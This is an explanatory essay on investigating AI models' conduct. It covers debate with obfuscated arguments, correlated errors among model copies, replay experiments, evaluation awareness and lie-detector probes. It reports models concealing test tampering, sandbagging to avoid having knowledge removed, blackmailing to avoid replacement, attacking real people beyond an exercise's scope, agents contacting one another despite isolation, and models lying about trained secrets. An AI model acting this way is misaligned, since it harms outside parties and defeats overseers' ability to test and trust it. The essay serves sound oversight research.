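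Before conflicting answers can be counted, someone has to decide which answers conflict. In the discussion under the *Writeup* post, one reader pointed out that "dog" and "canine" may or may not count as the same answer, depending on the dispute. Another warned that a debater could ask something so obscure and irrelevant that even honest copies would disagree. In that case the question causes the errors, and ten copies may all make them. Asking again in different words would help to show whether the wording was the cause.

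### Flaws that neither side can find

The NEXP result assumes that Alice can find the flaw in Bob's account, however long the account is. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater can often prevent this with an *obfuscated argument*, which both sides know is wrong although neither knows where the error is.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, the product of two large primes. An honest debater can use a standard test to prove that the number has smaller factors without finding them. The dishonest debater replies that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. At least one of those claims is false, but an honest debater who could always tell which one could also find the factors, and finding them is far beyond ordinary computing power.

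They did not think this example would defeat debate, because a judge could probably see that the two arguments are very different. But they thought they could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had studied. In one earlier debate, Barnes played both sides of a question about which of two pipes would squirt water farther. The dishonest side relied on Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure. As the honest debater, Barnes was fairly sure the argument was wrong but could not point to the mistake.

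Questioning copies exposes a debater who changes stories, but it doesn't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments. Such an argument can be perfectly consistent, and a copy can truthfully say it doesn't know where the error is. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes the worst case, in which exactly one step of a long argument is wrong and neither side knows which. The honest debater then has to check every step, so breaking the argument into parts saves no work.

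Brown-Cohen and colleagues offer a partial solution, *prover-estimator debate*. The prover splits a claim into smaller claims, and the estimator only has to assign each a probability. The prover must then argue that one of these probabilities is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that point. In the RSA example, the estimator could give each half of the argument a probability of 50%. To win, the prover would have to say which half deserves a higher probability, which it cannot do without knowing where the factors are. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average with about as much computation as a dishonest prover uses.

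However, some correct arguments lose. Suppose an argument has 50 independent steps, all necessary. An estimator who gives each step a probability of 98% gives the whole argument only 36%, and the prover may be unable to show that any single step's figure is too low. The method therefore needs *stable* arguments, whose conclusions don't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities.

A prover can make an argument more stable by offering many pieces of evidence for each claim. But the evidence must be sufficiently independent, and the debate itself doesn't check this. Answers from copies of one model probably aren't independent enough.

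### A hundred copies, about two witnesses

The two elders had different minds, so they thought of different trees. If two copies of a model had invented the scene in the garden, both might have said "oak" because they have the same trained values and that was the tree the model was most likely to name. Keeping them apart would then not have exposed the lie. Separate liars who match on a quarter of unplanned questions would match on all five about once in 1,000 attempts, but copies that match 80% of the time would do so about once in three.

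Statisticians have a formula for how many independent witnesses a group is worth:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Here *n* is the number of witnesses and *r* is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they always make errors together. For 100 copies with a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is 100/50.5, or about two. Adding more copies hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/*r*.

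*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the formula from the *variance* of an average, which measures how much the average varies by chance. If each of *n* independent votes is right with probability *p*, the share of right votes has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. A correlation of *r* between the votes multiplies this variance by 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*. The effective number is the number of independent votes that would give the same variance. This number describes an average over many questions, so the copies may be worth fewer independent votes on a particular question.

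In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) measured the correlation between repeated answers from a single model. They had seven open models judge, ten times per item, whether answers to reasoning questions agreed with a reference answer. On a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlation was between 0.50 and 0.93, depending on the model and the prompt. Ten answers were therefore worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. The largest of these models had 32 billion parameters, so the figures may differ for today's leading models.

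### Asking a different model

An obvious remedy is to question models from different developers. Kohli (2026) tested this in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* with nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, the models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted an answer as right if it matched the most common answer among 100 people.

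The nine models' votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Their majority answer was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. All nine gave the same answer on 319 items and were wrong on 29 of them (9.1%). If the models had been independent, their unanimous answers would almost never have been wrong.

In Kohli's data, the nine models were unanimous on about 40% of the items where the majority was right and 10% of those where it was wrong, so unanimity multiplied the odds that the majority was right by about 4. That is useful evidence, but much weaker than agreement among nine independent witnesses would be.

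People's errors are correlated too. Kohli estimates that ten human answers on these tests were worth between four and six independent ones. Many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, which may explain some of the shared "errors". But even on the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models' answers were worth only 2.7 independent ones.

Studies differ on how much it helps to choose a model from another family. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge configurations to check product labels for online shops, found an average correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. The panel did better than any single judge, and adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. In Kohli's experiment, the averages were much closer, at about 0.44 and 0.39, and each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different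 families. The highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

*Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) had five models classify software packages and found that their combined answers were equivalent to about 1.6 independent evaluations.

| Source | Witnesses | Average correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Martinez | 10 answers from one model | 0.50 to 0.93 | 1.07 to 1.81 |
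| *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* | 5 models | about 0.52 (calculated from the effective number) | 1.6 |
| Kohli | 9 models from 7 families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 judge configurations | 0.36 | 2.6 |

The tasks differ, so the rows aren't a fair contest between methods. But none of these groups was worth even three independent witnesses.

Models also tend to choose the same wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but there was no way to tell from the vote which model to believe.

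The problem may get worse as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that those with the same developer, the same architecture or a similar size were more likely to share wrong answers. More accurate models also had more correlated errors, especially when both models in a pair were accurate.

Models may answer confidently even when they share an error. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with several Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. When the models gave the same wrong answer, they usually repeated it across runs. There were few such cases, though, and some of the overlap could have been chance.

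These results seem to conflict with the earlier finding by Tan and colleagues that a second model seldom shared the first model's stable mistakes. The type of question may explain part of the difference. A multiple-choice question offers only a few wrong answers, so two mistaken models will often agree by chance. Tan and colleagues also counted a mistake as shared only if the second model made it consistently.

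Before choosing a second model to check the first, an examiner can measure how often the two give the same wrong answer. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) runs each model five times on each question and compares every run of one model with every run of the other, which gives 25 pairs. The score is the number of pairs in which both models give the same wrong answer, divided by the number in which at least one is wrong. Suppose the first model gives the same wrong answer in three of its five runs, the second gives that answer in two, and the other runs are right. Both models are then wrong in 6 pairs and at least one is wrong in 19, so the score is 6/19, or about 32%. A second model with a lower score would be a better check on the first.

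### Getting more out of copies

Disagreement between copies can still be useful evidence. Suppose two copies agree on a detail 95% of the time when it is true and 80% of the time when they have invented it. Agreement then multiplies the odds that the detail is true by only about 1.2, but disagreement multiplies the odds that it is false by 4.

The best questions for separate copies have no obvious default answer. Copies that invent a test run may all say that the tests passed, but they are less likely to invent the same running time or warning message. An honest copy can find those details in its context if the software recorded them there.

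The examiner should also save the copies just before the agent writes its report, so that they have to answer from the record of the work. Copies saved later can all read the report and repeat it, like witnesses who have memorized the same script. The copies also need to be kept from contacting one another. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents managed to contact one another although OpenAI had meant to isolate them.

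Even then, copies with the same context have all seen the same evidence. Two human witnesses are valuable partly because they stood in different places, and an examiner can imitate this by giving each copy something different to inspect. When the coding agent reported "Done", a hundred copies that had seen only the successful upload would probably have agreed that the work was finished, but one that opened the pull request could have seen that nothing in it had changed.

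## Replaying the moment with the facts changed

Questioning copies of a model can reveal inconsistencies in its account, but a consistent account may still leave out why the model acted. A lawyer who suspects a motive can ask a witness, "Would you have done the same if the client had been someone else?" The witness may not know, and may have a reason to lie. With a model, the examiner can change the client, run the model again from the same point and see what it does.

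Researchers call this kind of investigation *model forensics* or *model incrimination*. Its main purpose is to tell misconduct from mistakes. If a coding agent puts a bug in the software that monitors it, the agent may be trying to escape oversight or may have misunderstood the code. Clearer instructions might prevent a misunderstanding, but they wouldn't stop an agent that was trying to escape oversight.

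### How a replay works

*Model Incrimination* recommends reading the chain of thought for possible motives and then testing them by changing the model's situation. A chain of thought can omit what drove a decision, so the examiner also tests any other motives that seem plausible, including innocent ones.

For each suspected motive, the examiner changes one feature of the situation that should affect the model's behavior only if that motive is causing it. The examiner then runs both versions many times and compares how often the behavior occurs in each.

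Each version has to be run many times because the model's output is partly random. Suppose a model misbehaves in 65 of 100 runs of the original and 56 of 100 runs of the altered version. The margin of error on that difference is about 13 percentage points, so the 9-point drop could easily be chance. A 30-point drop would be hard to explain by chance.

### The funding email

In 2026, Aditya and Gerson, researchers in a program called MATS, applied the method to Kimi K2.5, an open model from China. They asked it to improve an email seeking investment for a company. In the company's files, the model found a legal review showing that the main client, a security agency in Myanmar, was using the product to track members of an ethnic minority. The model disclosed this in the email in 65% of runs.

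The chain of thought contained several possible motives, including ethics, the law and protecting the investors. It also often included remarks that nobody was closely supervising the work. The researchers changed the files and instructions to test each of these.

| Change | Runs in which the model raised the alarm |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| The company tracks vehicles instead of people | 35% |
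| The instructions no longer mention the lack of supervision | 51% |
| The review states that investors face no risk | 54% |
| The review states that the work is lawful | 56% |
| The model reads that disclosure would probably ruin the company | 57% |
| The client is in Sweden instead of Myanmar | 59% |
| Several factors removed together | about 3% |

When the researchers replaced the surveillance with unremarkable business, the model never raised the alarm, which confirmed that it was reacting to the surveillance.

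The ethical content had the largest effect of any single factor. Lawyers call something a *but-for* cause if the result would not have happened without it. If removing the ethical content never makes the model more likely to raise the alarm, that content was a but-for cause of about 46% of the alarms (30 of every 65), and the other factors were enough to produce the rest. The experiment can't show which alarms were which, so it reveals more about the model's general tendencies than about its motive on one occasion.

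Testing one factor at a time can also hide a cause that matters only when the model has few other reasons to speak up. Moving the client to Sweden had little effect at first, but it cut the rate from 19% to 3% after the researchers had removed several other reasons for concern, including signs that the company was misleading investors.

To compare these results with the model's own account, the researchers required it to write a note justifying each change to the email. When it raised the alarm, it cited investor protection in 100% of cases, the law in 97% and ethics in 84%. An examiner who trusted those figures would have ranked ethics third, but the model had listed every motive that applied, which made the weak ones look as important as the strong ones. When the researchers asked it to rank its motives, it most often put human rights first, in line with the replays.

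The model's motive was not purely ethical, though. It raised the alarm in 88% of runs when the email was going to the company's board, but in only 29% for a reporter and 11% for landlords. It seems to have been concerned mainly with warning people who might lose money. For the 70 runs in which it had warned investors, the researchers asked whether it did so because the investors might lose money or because they had the power to hold the company to account. It chose the risk of losing money every time.

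The notes were also useful for checking the edits. After the change from people to vehicles, human rights disappeared from the model's stated motives, but other ethical reasons still appeared in 26% of cases, so the edit had not removed all the ethical content. Tracking vehicles is also less likely to cause a scandal, so the edit may have removed some of the financial risk too, and ethics may not explain the whole 30-point drop.

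### A note from an earlier self

Aditya and Gerson also found an unexpected motive when they gave DeepSeek R1 a simple math test and asked it to report anything suspicious. A file contained a note in which an earlier copy of R1 supposedly explained that it had made the questions too easy so that nobody could properly assess the models for use in autonomous weapons. R1 concealed the tampering in 46.9% of runs.

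When the note came from a human whistleblower with the same objection to autonomous weapons, R1 concealed the tampering in only 7.4% of runs, which suggests that the objection alone doesn't fully explain why R1 concealed it when the note came from an earlier copy of itself. For the other models tested, changing the author at most halved the rate. R1's chain of thought often included the argument that it was the same model as the note's author and should act consistently with it, although the researchers had invented the earlier copy.

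They checked two other explanations. R1 might not have thought the question covered the note, but when the note said that the earlier copy had tampered with the test for fun, R1 failed to report it in only one of 86 runs. Or R1 might have trusted a note from itself more than one from a person, but it expressed doubt about the note at similar rates in both versions (12.2% and 16.6%).

Human witnesses also try to stay consistent with their earlier statements, which is why lawyers get them to commit to an account. A false record of earlier conduct was enough to make R1 do the same. An examiner who gives a model notes from previous sessions may therefore influence how it behaves as well as what it knows.

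### Clearing a guilty model

In a companion article, Gerson and Aditya studied *sandbagging*, deliberately performing badly on a test. They told a model they wanted to know whether it could be deployed. It then read a document stating that models scoring above 50% on an arithmetic test would not be deployed and would have some of their knowledge removed. DeepSeek R1 scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs, although it could get nearly perfect scores. OpenAI's o3 did so in 31.6% of runs.

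In its chain of thought, R1 often interpreted the document as an instruction to do badly. The researchers deleted the sentence about deployment, lengthened the document and moved the warning about high scores to a list of past changes, with a note that the policy still applied. The sandbagging rates fell to 4.2% for R1 and 0% for o3, and the researchers concluded that confusion fully explained the sandbagging, which had looked like self-preservation.

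A critic with detailed knowledge of the o3 case objected that some combination of edits will almost always make misbehavior disappear, letting an investigator say that the model was confused. The critic thought earlier experiments with a wider range of changes had shown that o3 really was trying to get deployed, so the study had wrongly cleared it. The critic also warned that models often persuade themselves that the user wanted what they did, so the chain of thought misleads an investigator looking for signs of confusion.

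The researchers replied that they had not searched for an edit that worked. They had designed the changes for R1 to address only the confusion, and then tried them on o3 once. They had ruled out telling the model not to sandbag. But they conceded that they had not investigated o3 rigorously, that their statement about it could mislead people, and that they should have discussed the earlier results.

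The objection is strong because the edits may have changed two things at once. Moving the warning to a list of past changes makes it look less like an instruction, but it also makes the consequences easier to overlook. Sandbagging could fall for either reason. A better test would keep the wording and change only the consequence, for example by having a low score prevent deployment. A model that mistook the warning for an instruction would still tend to score low, while one acting to get deployed would try to score high.

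Sometimes several experiments find no good evidence of guilt but still can't rule it out. *Model Incrimination* found that another model, Kimi K2 Thinking, took shortcuts because it tended to avoid effort. The researchers found no good evidence that it knew it was going against the user's wishes, but flaws in their tests limited what they could conclude. Nobody has an independent record of a model's motives, so the researchers relied on agreement between different kinds of experiment.

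### Rerunning from a single sentence

An examiner can also change the model's reasoning instead of its situation. In *Thought Branches* (2025), Macar, Bogdan and colleagues reran models from individual sentences in their chains of thought. They measured a sentence's effect by comparing what happened after the model wrote it with what happened when the model wrote something else at that point.

One study used scenarios in which a model facing replacement could blackmail someone to prevent it. The models sometimes wrote about wanting to survive. Replacing those sentences had little effect on whether the model went on to blackmail anyone, although a lawyer reading the transcript would probably have treated them as a confession of motive.

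A model may return to a deleted idea a few sentences later, so the researchers also resampled each time it came back. Aditya and Gerson did something similar with R1, repeatedly replacing sentences about the earlier copy, and the rate of concealment fell from 46.9% to 33.0%. Those sentences had some effect, but only about a third as much as changing the author of the note. The author's identity may also have influenced R1 in ways it didn't write down.

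### Predicting the result of a replay

Replays can be expensive, and sometimes an examiner can't recreate the original situation. Reading the model's activations might substitute for a replay if it revealed what caused the behavior. *Would this change your answer?* tested this with an automated system called CHIVE, which Anthropic researchers and fellows published in August 2026.

CHIVE samples 30 responses to each prompt, and an AI investigator looks for unexpected behavior. The investigator then runs 5 to 15 experiments, each with an edited prompt, to find the cause. In one case, a model made a coding error when a function had parameters called "min" and "max", apparently because the names were misleading. The investigator can test this explanation by renaming the parameters and checking whether the error still occurs.

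The researchers then gave other AI agents the original transcript and asked them to predict whether an edit would change the behavior. Some agents could also use one of three tools that translate activations into descriptions or recognizable concepts. None of the tools improved the predictions overall. They helped in some cases, but in others they missed the relevant information or misled the agent. Their output usually included both the behavior and the suspected cause, but almost never indicated that the cause had led to the behavior.

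Most of the behaviors in this test were simple, such as coding mistakes, and the tools may be more useful for detecting behavior like an attempt to fool a grader. They may also help show what a model believed, rather than what caused its behavior. But the researchers concluded that claims about causes based on these tools are only suggestive until someone tests them experimentally.

They had more success training models to answer the lawyer's question directly. They showed two Qwen models their own transcripts and trained them to predict whether an edit to the transcript would have changed what they did. The models also became better at predicting whether removing a planted hint would change their answers, although their training included no examples of hints.

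### Two attacks on real targets

In 2026, investigators used replays to study real attacks by Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's September assessment describes one attack during a cybersecurity test. The model was supposed to be offline, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database.

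Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its chain of thought that it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic said that the Claude models in its incidents seemed to believe this. By September, Anthropic had decided that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what they wrote.

When Anthropic replayed the transcript with edits that made it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 became more willing to acknowledge possible harm but continued to attack. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. If the attack had depended on a sincere belief that nothing was real, weaker evidence should have had at least some effect on it. Copies that saw individual command outputs without the rest of the transcript were also much more likely to recognize them as signs of a real system.

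The replays also made the result of another test less reassuring to Anthropic. An internal research model had stopped its attack after identifying its target as real, but when Anthropic reran it from points in the transcript, it usually kept attacking. It may therefore have stopped the first time by luck. A cross-examiner could not have checked this, because the events in a court case happen only once and can't be rerun.

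In a separate incident in July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked Mythos 5 to retrieve secret data from a simulated network and deliberately allowed it internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real developer's project and created fake accounts to pressure the developer into approving it.

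In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) returned to the moment just before the model submitted the code. They replaced the long transcript with a summary of the work so far, as the original software did when the context filled up. Then they inserted up to 16 statements indicating that the developer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. In some runs they let the model continue while another AI system simulated the results of its commands. In others they asked it about the developer.

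After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. After the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be from about 4% to 30%.

Five other models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, also frequently attacked in situations where they said an attack would cause harm. The size of this mismatch depended on the question. When the researchers asked just whether the developer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear mismatch.

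The researchers also examined the reasons models gave for thinking the developer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for Claude in the developer's project, though many human programmers have such files. In 12% it cited the date being 2026, which was the actual year. The researchers found 15 kinds of clearly invalid reason, and every one favored the conclusion that would let the model continue. They call this *motivated reasoning*. It makes the first step of a forensic investigation harder, because a transcript full of such reasoning looks like evidence of an honest mistake.

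### What the examiner loses with a reset

A lawyer can hold a witness to an admission that an act would be harmful. AISI's results show why this doesn't work with a model after a reset. The copy that answers the question and the copy that continues the task start from the same point, but neither has any record of what the other does, so the first copy's admission can't restrain the second.

The examiner can put the earlier answers into the new context, but the model then reads them as text. It may treat them as binding, as R1 did with its supposed earlier conduct, or ignore them. Either way, adding them changes the situation being tested.

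This also affects how a model answers "Why did you do it?" It may be interpreting the transcript as an outsider would and giving the most plausible explanation for what it reads. If the whole transcript is still in its context, the model processes the text again and may recover some information about the original decision. But Lindsey's experiments, described earlier, suggest that this kind of self-knowledge is unreliable. If a summary has replaced the transcript, the model no longer has access to any reason the summary leaves out.

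A model's answers can also depend on who might read them. When Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 about the PyPI attack, its answers were inconsistent, and it was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its response. What a model says it would do can differ from what it does. In the funding-email study, Aditya and Gerson showed Kimi K2.5 part of a run and asked what it would do. It said it would raise the alarm in 78% of cases, but it did so in 65% when it was doing the task.

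### When the model recognizes the test

The main threat to replays is *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognizes this may behave better in the replay than in the original situation. The examiner would then wrongly conclude that the edit had removed the motive, or that a newer model lacked it.

Aditya and Gerson distinguish this from *simulation awareness*, in which the model notices that its surroundings are artificial but not what the test measures. Simulation awareness can make behavior look worse, because a model may do things in a simulation that it would not do to real people. In their funding-email study, Kimi K2.5 mentioned a possible test in fewer than 10% of runs and behaved almost identically in the rest.

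Evaluation awareness was a more serious problem for AISI. Järviniemi and colleagues followed up the July incident with 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises, each giving the model a chance to attack someone outside the exercise. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The newer Claude models tried much less often than Mythos 5, with rates of 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and 0% for Opus 5.5.

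Those newer models also suspected far more often that the exercise was a test of their alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend). Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of its chains of thought. Suppose a model attacks in 30% of the runs in which it suspects nothing and never attacks when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test 90% of the time, it will attack in 3% of runs overall. A model that attacks in 3% of runs whether or not it suspects a test would get the same score, but it would be much safer when nothing suggested a test.

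AISI therefore could not say whether the newer models were better aligned or just better at recognizing the test. In its September assessment of the earlier incidents, Anthropic leaned toward better training as the explanation, but presented this as a hypothesis. On an evaluation it had not used in training, it had found less biased reasoning in Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 than in its earlier models. Adding more alignment exercises to the training also reduced biased reasoning on that evaluation. In Anthropic's simulated version of the PyPI attack, the two newer models still took harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5, but only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

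Both organizations published assessments of the AISI incident on October 23. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about whether training or evaluation awareness explains the improvement. But AISI says only that it can't rule out evaluation awareness. Both explanations could be partly right, since training may have made the newer models less biased and evaluation awareness may have hidden some of the remaining bad behavior.

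A low attack rate can be misleading for other reasons too. GPT-5.5 never delivered malicious code in AISI's exercises, but the reasons in its chain of thought were mostly practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account. It might have attacked if the attack had been easier.

A model may recognize a test without writing so, which means that counting the runs in which it mentions one doesn't solve the problem. Anthropic has used its activation-reading tools to look for this unwritten recognition. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the tools linked evaluation awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic gave little indication of how much this awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

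An examiner could try to measure that with another replay, removing whatever gave the test away and checking whether the model behaves differently. The examiner would need to know which clues the model noticed and be able to remove them. AISI could not safely let its replays reach the real internet, so it simulated the results of every command. In 89% of runs of the 100 exercises, GPT-6 Astra stated that the results it received were fabricated, and AISI left it out of the main analysis of the replays because it was too aware of the simulation.

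## Lie detectors for people and for models

A replay can show what caused a model to act, but it can't directly show whether the model believed a statement when making it. To find that out, researchers have built lie detectors that use a model's answer probabilities or its activations. American courts have dealt with lie detectors for people since the 1920s and have mostly excluded them as evidence, for reasons that also apply to many of the detectors built for models.

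### Why courts distrust lie detectors

In 1921, James Frye told police in Washington, D.C., that he had shot a doctor. He later told his lawyers that he had made this up so that he could split the reward money with a detective. According to *Frye's Backstory* (2014), a history of the case, the lawyers found a psychologist, William Moulton Marston. Marston measured Frye's blood pressure while questioning him in jail and concluded that the confession was a lie.

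According to the theory the D.C. Circuit summarized in *Frye v. United States* (1923), telling the truth takes no effort, while lying takes an effort that raises blood pressure. In theory, an honest person who is nervous about the test starts with high blood pressure and gradually calms down, but a liar's pressure keeps rising as the questions get closer to the lie.

The trial judge would not let Marston testify or repeat the test in front of the jury. The appeals court agreed, because a scientific principle had to have "gained general acceptance" in its field before an expert could rely on it in court. The jury convicted Frye of second-degree murder, but he never accepted responsibility, so there is no agreed account of what happened to check Marston's result against.

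The modern polygraph records breathing, sweating and blood pressure. In the usual test, the examiner compares a person's reactions to questions about the crime with their reactions to questions about wrongdoing in general.

Edward Scheffer, an Air Force informant, passed a polygraph in which he denied using drugs. He had given a urine sample shortly before, and it later tested positive for methamphetamine. At his court-martial, Scheffer said he had taken the drug unknowingly. He tried to introduce the polygraph result, but a military rule banned such evidence. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the ban in *United States v. Scheffer* (1998).

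Eight of the nine justices agreed that scientists were divided enough about the polygraph's accuracy to make the ban reasonable. Some estimates put it at 87%, and others at little better than a coin toss. The Court added that even if scientists settled that question, they would still disagree about *countermeasures*, the tricks people use to alter their physical responses and fool the examiner.

Four of the eight justices in the majority also argued that a fingerprint expert tells jurors something they couldn't work out for themselves, while a polygraph examiner only offers a second opinion on whether to believe the witness. Jurors might defer to that opinion because it looks scientific. The other four rejected this argument because they thought it underestimated jurors. Justice Stevens, the lone dissenter, pointed to studies in which polygraphs misjudged honest people more often than liars.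 If that is right, passing a polygraph test is stronger evidence of honesty than failing one is of lying.

### How accurate is the polygraph?

Five years later, the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviewed 57 studies and concluded that polygraph tests about a specific incident could distinguish lies from truth "well above chance, though well below perfection", at least when the people tested had no training in countermeasures. One reason for the errors is that no physical response is unique to lying. An honest person who is afraid of being disbelieved may show the same responses as a liar who is afraid of being caught.

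The National Research Council rated the studies with an accuracy index, the probability that the test gives a randomly chosen liar a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen truth-teller, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Language-model researchers call the same measure the *AUC*, for "area under the curve". The council found a median of 0.86 in laboratory studies and 0.89 in studies of real investigations, and thought both were probably too high. Among studies that set the test to flag about 10% of honest people, the share of liars it caught ranged from 43% to 100%.

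The AUC measures how well a test ranks people, but an examiner also has to choose a threshold above which to call someone a liar. The council imagined using a test with an AUC of 0.90 on 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. A threshold low enough to catch 8 of the spies would also flag 1,598 loyal employees. Raising it enough to flag only 39 loyal employees would reduce the number of spies caught to 2.

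It was also hard to know how often the polygraph was right. In the laboratory, researchers knew who was lying because they had staged the crimes, but the participants had little to lose. In real investigations the stakes were high, but researchers often had to rely on confessions to determine who was guilty, and the test itself may have prompted the confession. Researchers who test lie detectors on language models face much the same choice between staged lies and real ones.

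### Answer probabilities

Pacchiardi and colleagues introduced an early lie detector for language models in 2023. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) built their own version and compared it with newer methods. After the model makes a statement, the examiner asks it 50 yes-or-no questions unrelated to the statement. The model must answer without reasoning first, and the examiner records the probability the model assigned to each answer.

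For each question *i*, the examiner calculates

*x*ᵢ = log(probability of "yes") − log(probability of "no")

If the model gives "yes" 80% and "no" 20%, *x* is the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.4. The detector then combines the 50 numbers into one score:

*z* = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₅₀*x*₅₀

The estimated probability of a lie is 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ). To find the constant *b* and the weights *w*, the researchers tell a model to answer some science questions honestly and others falsely, ask the 50 questions each time, and fit the values that best separate the two groups. They use only science questions that the model can answer correctly, so that a false answer isn't a mistake.

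The method assumes that lying about one thing slightly changes how a model answers questions about everything else. Like Marston's test, it looks for a side effect of lying. The original version had an AUC of 0.76 on lies told to achieve a goal. Its main attraction was that it needed no access to the model's activations.

### Activation probes

An *activation probe* is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes at each layer as it processes text. Each layer of the Qwen model used in both 2026 studies discussed below produces 5,120 of these numbers for every piece of text. The simplest probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. The researchers fit the weights on examples of honest and dishonest answers, much as they do for the 50 questions.

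Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published a probe of this kind in 2025, trained on statements of fact that followed instructions either to be honest or to deceive. They reported that it caught at least 96% of lies while flagging 1% of ordinary answers. Cooney and colleagues tried to reproduce this result and found that the published code did not set the threshold as the paper described. With the threshold set as described, the probe caught 73.2% of lies.

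Cooney and colleagues also developed a probe that reads the model's activations at the word "yes" or "no" after the examiner asks, "Did you lie in the last message?"

The researchers trained this probe on questions about which country a famous city is in. They told the model to answer honestly, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it. An honest model and a model that denies its lie both answer "no" when asked whether they lied, so the probe has to distinguish them by a difference in their activations.

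### Lying on instruction and lying from training

Cooney and colleagues tested three detectors of these kinds and a fourth that used another model, GPT-5.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 Pro read the whole transcript, including the chain of thought, and judged whether the model being tested had lied.

In the first set of tests, 31 open models answered trivia questions under prompts that encouraged either honesty or lying. Each model faced only questions it got right under a neutral prompt. All four detectors tended to work better on more capable models, which is encouraging because an examiner will most want to check the most capable ones. But lying on instruction resembles the staged crimes in polygraph research, and an examiner is more likely to worry about a model that has learned to lie in training.

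For the second set, the researchers built 13 *model organisms*, models trained to have a known flaw or secret so that others can test detection methods on them. They wrote instructions describing a secret behavior and how to deny it, collected a model's responses under those instructions, and had another model make small corrections. They then trained the original model on the corrected responses without the instructions.

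One model organism secretly assumed that every user was a woman. It used the feminine form of the verb when asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French. When a user asked whether it believed they were male or female, it wrote in its chain of thought that it knew the user was female, but answered that it had no information about this.

The table compares the detectors' median *balanced accuracy* on prompted and trained lies. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers judged honest, so guessing at random would score about 0.5.

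| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUC, prompted lies | AUC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| Probe based on Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

Part of the fall in balanced accuracy came from the threshold. On trained lies, the second detector still scored the lie higher than the honest answer in about three out of four pairs, but its balanced accuracy was almost at chance. The researchers had set the threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of answers to ordinary requests, and this evidently separated an organism's lies from its honest answers poorly.

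To test whether training had made the lies harder to detect, the researchers prompted the original, untrained models with the instructions for the gender secret. The first two detectors still did badly, so they seem to struggle with this kind of lie whether or not the model was trained to tell it. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the prompted models, which suggests that training did make the lies harder for it to detect.

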